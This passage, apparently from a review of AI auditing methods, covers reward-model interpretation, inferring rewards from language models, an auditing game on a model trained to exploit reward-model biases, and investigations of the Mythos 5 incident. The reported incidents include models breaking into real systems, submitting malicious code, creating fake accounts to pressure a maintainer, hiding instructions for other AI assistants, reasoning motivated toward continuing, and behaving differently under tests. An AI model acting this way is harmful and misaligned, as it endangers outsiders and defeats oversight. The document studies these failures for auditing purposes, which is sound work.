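Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human preferences from a website where people vote on pairs of concepts. This comparison tests whether the models share people's preferences, but not whether someone who has read the extreme tokens can predict how a model will score a new reply.

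### Turning preferences into principles

An auditor can also go back to the data that taught the reward model its preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of human comparisons into a short list of principles in plain language, called a constitution:

maximize agreement(p₀, p_M(c)) over constitutions c with at most *n* principles

Here p₀ stands for the original preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences that a language model *M* expresses when it follows the constitution. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. This has the same form as Lage and colleagues' definition of a policy summary, with principles in place of examples.

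The algorithm has five steps. A language model proposes principles that could explain the comparisons. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then tests how well each remaining principle reproduces the original preferences, and the program keeps those that do best.

Principles are quick to read, but they have the same ambiguity as a reward inferred from behavior. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparisons, people chose an answer that was both longer and more polite. "Prefer longer answers" and "prefer polite answers" then fit the data equally well. Only a comparison between a long rude answer and a short polite one could separate them, and if the dataset has none, the algorithm can't tell which principle is right. A reward model trained on the same data would still give scores to such a pair, so an auditor could create one by editing existing answers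 and see which answer the model scores higher.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues train a network to break down the differences between answers into a small number of features, instead of asking a language model to guess at reasons. They then describe each feature in words and measure how well it predicts people's choices. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what could be predicted. In votes from a public website that compares chatbots, people tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of a toxic answer, which anyone training a reward model on those votes would want to know first. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a method for expressing in natural language what a preference model has inferred, so that people can edit it as well as read it.

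*Inverse Constitutional AI* measures agreement by testing how well a language model can use a constitution to predict preferences. A constitution that lets a language model reproduce 80% of the preferences might be less useful to a person making the same predictions, or more useful. The studies of stated rewards give some reason to worry that it would be less useful, since people who had read a robot's exact weights still planned its routes badly. But applying "prefer polite answers" to two paragraphs should be easier than planning a route, at least until two principles conflict.

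### What a language model's answers reveal about its reward

Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their products, so an auditor may have to infer the reward from the language model itself. This is inverse reinforcement learning again, and RLHF makes one version of it surprisingly simple. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

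π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, this gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × ln( [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] / [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Suppose training raises one answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.08 and lowers another's from 0.04 to 0.02. The first becomes four times as likely and the second half as likely, so their rewards differ by β × ln 8, or about 2.1β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this relationship in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model.

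When a language model samples its answers, an auditor can infer how much better one answer is than another under the model's objective, because the formula gives an equation. With a robot that always takes its best action, the auditor gets only an inequality, since the chosen action was at least as good as the others. If the auditor doesn't know β, the scale of the differences between answers remains unknown, and the formula can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. The formula also requires the answers' probabilities before training. Christian and colleagues found that the most likely one-word replies of trained language models were often words like "The" and "A". One reason may be that such words were already common before training, which dividing by π₀ corrects for.

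Real training doesn't reach the ideal balance, so the inferred reward will be approximate. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to language models that had learned to avoid toxic text. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 80% accuracy, but the study didn't test people's own predictions. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model, as expected from IRL theory.

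People did take part in an exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about. Its objective, in effect, was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where users wouldn't want it.

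Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The sample is small, but access to the training data seems to explain the difference. Chocolate in a soup recipe looks like an isolated quirk, so someone who can only ask questions has to come across several such quirks and guess what connects them. Someone who can search the training data can find documents that state the connection.

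The exercise measured whether the teams could name the objective, which is closer to guessing a robot's weights than to predicting its route. A team that had found the objective could probably have predicted the model's behavior on a bias the team knew about, but the researchers didn't score this.

### Finding the transcripts worth reading

The usual example of an agent's behavior is a transcript, which records what the model wrote, what it did with its tools and what the tools returned. A transcript of a long task can fill hundreds of pages, and a company may have millions of transcripts. People can't read them all, so auditors have to choose which ones to look at.

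An audit can go wrong first by drawing its examples from an incomplete pool. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and in some cases they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

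Anthropic then widened the pool to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A filter this broad is a sensible response to a missed incident, but Claude is from the same model family as the models under investigation, so it could overlook the same problems they would.

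Reading transcripts at random works badly when the important behavior is rare. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who read five of those 43 transcripts at random would have a 29% chance of seeing none of the nine and an 88% chance of missing the most serious one. Reading only the most serious one would give a misleading idea of what the model usually does.

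Companies therefore use automatic monitors to pick transcripts for people to review. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes one that passes about 50 a week to human reviewers. Such a monitor can miss the most important cases. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions because the model had written down reasons that seemed to justify them. Choosing critical states by a robot's own Q-values has a similar problem, since it leaves out any danger that the robot hasn't learned to recognize.

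### Replaying an incident with different facts

In the most serious of the nine runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas". A reader of the transcript would naturally conclude that it attacked because it thought they were part of the simulation.

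Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run with different facts. Models that work on long tasks periodically summarize what they have done so far and continue from the summary. This gave the researchers a convenient place to intervene:

1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
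2. They added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program without internet access invented realistic results for its actions.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

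With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The natural explanation therefore can't fully explain the attacks, because the model attacked just as often when it could tell, at least when asked, that the target was real.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they still found concerning. The result also suggests that a direct prohibition affected the model far more than facts about who would be harmed. A single transcript could not have shown this difference. The replays show the reader the same situation with one kind of fact changed, which is the contrast that Booth and colleagues recommended for teaching people about robots.

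The additions were random combinations, and the published results are averages over them, so the replays show how the amount of evidence affected the model but not which piece mattered most. An investigator choosing a few transcripts for others to read would do well to vary one fact at a time and keep the pairs where the behavior changes, plus one or two where it surprisingly doesn't.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behavior was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, someone who predicted Mythos 5's behavior from its own answers would mostly have been wrong. A robot that states its reward weights is at least reporting the numbers it plans with, but a language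 model's answers about what it would do may not reflect how it chooses its actions.

The model's written reasoning needs the same caution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses an AI assistant would be about as likely to have that file, so it shouldn't move an observer toward either explanation. All the invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would allow the model to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and think training models to complete tasks probably caused it, though they had no access to the training process.

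### One hundred scenarios instead of one

A replay shows what drives a model in only one situation, so the researchers also generated 100 different simulated hacking exercises. In each, the model started from a summary of failed attempts and could try to get further by attacking somebody outside the exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For the other runs, it gives the main reason for not trying that appeared in the model's reasoning.

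| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
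| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In the last two rows, neither model ever tried to deliver malicious code, so a person who saw only the delivery rate would expect the same from both. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason for going no further. It might well deliver an attack in a scenario where doing so was easier, so that is the scenario to show people.

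Järviniemi and colleagues print short excerpts from the models' reasoning next to these rates. They chose the excerpts for clarity from a few random examples that a classifier had flagged, and they label them as cherry-picked. Such excerpts help readers understand what a category means, but readers need the rates to know how often it occurs.

A language model may recognize that a scenario designed to reveal its objective is a test and act differently, unlike a delivery robot, which drives around the mud whether or not the map is a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked much less. The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra poses a slightly different problem because its reasoning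 stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. It might or might not attack less on the real internet. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) use constructed scenarios to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and any such test is open to the same doubt.

The more artificial a scenario looks, the less people can learn from its transcript about ordinary use. An auditor could start from real transcripts, as in the replays, and change them as little as possible. A model can still recognize the simulation, though, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it did so too often.

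### When the developer picks the examples

Outsiders usually see only the transcripts that a company gives them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to an internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

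There can be good reasons to withhold examples. Anthropic kept specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version so that they wouldn't appear in search results or in the data that trains future models. But readers of the public version couldn't tell that the omissions were biased in one direction. The participants who saw an incomplete set of critical states for Pong had much the same difficulty.

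The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so Anthropic had also chosen the examples they saw. The company had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. In AISI's investigation, however, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked from the complete transcripts, which AISI is sharing with METR for an independent review.

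Neither AISI's investigation nor METR's review reports a test of whether people who had read the chosen transcripts could predict what a model would do next. Such a test would be easy to build from the replays. Participants could read a few transcripts, then read a new summary with some facts changed and predict whether the model will attack. Their predictions would be checked against the simulated continuation.
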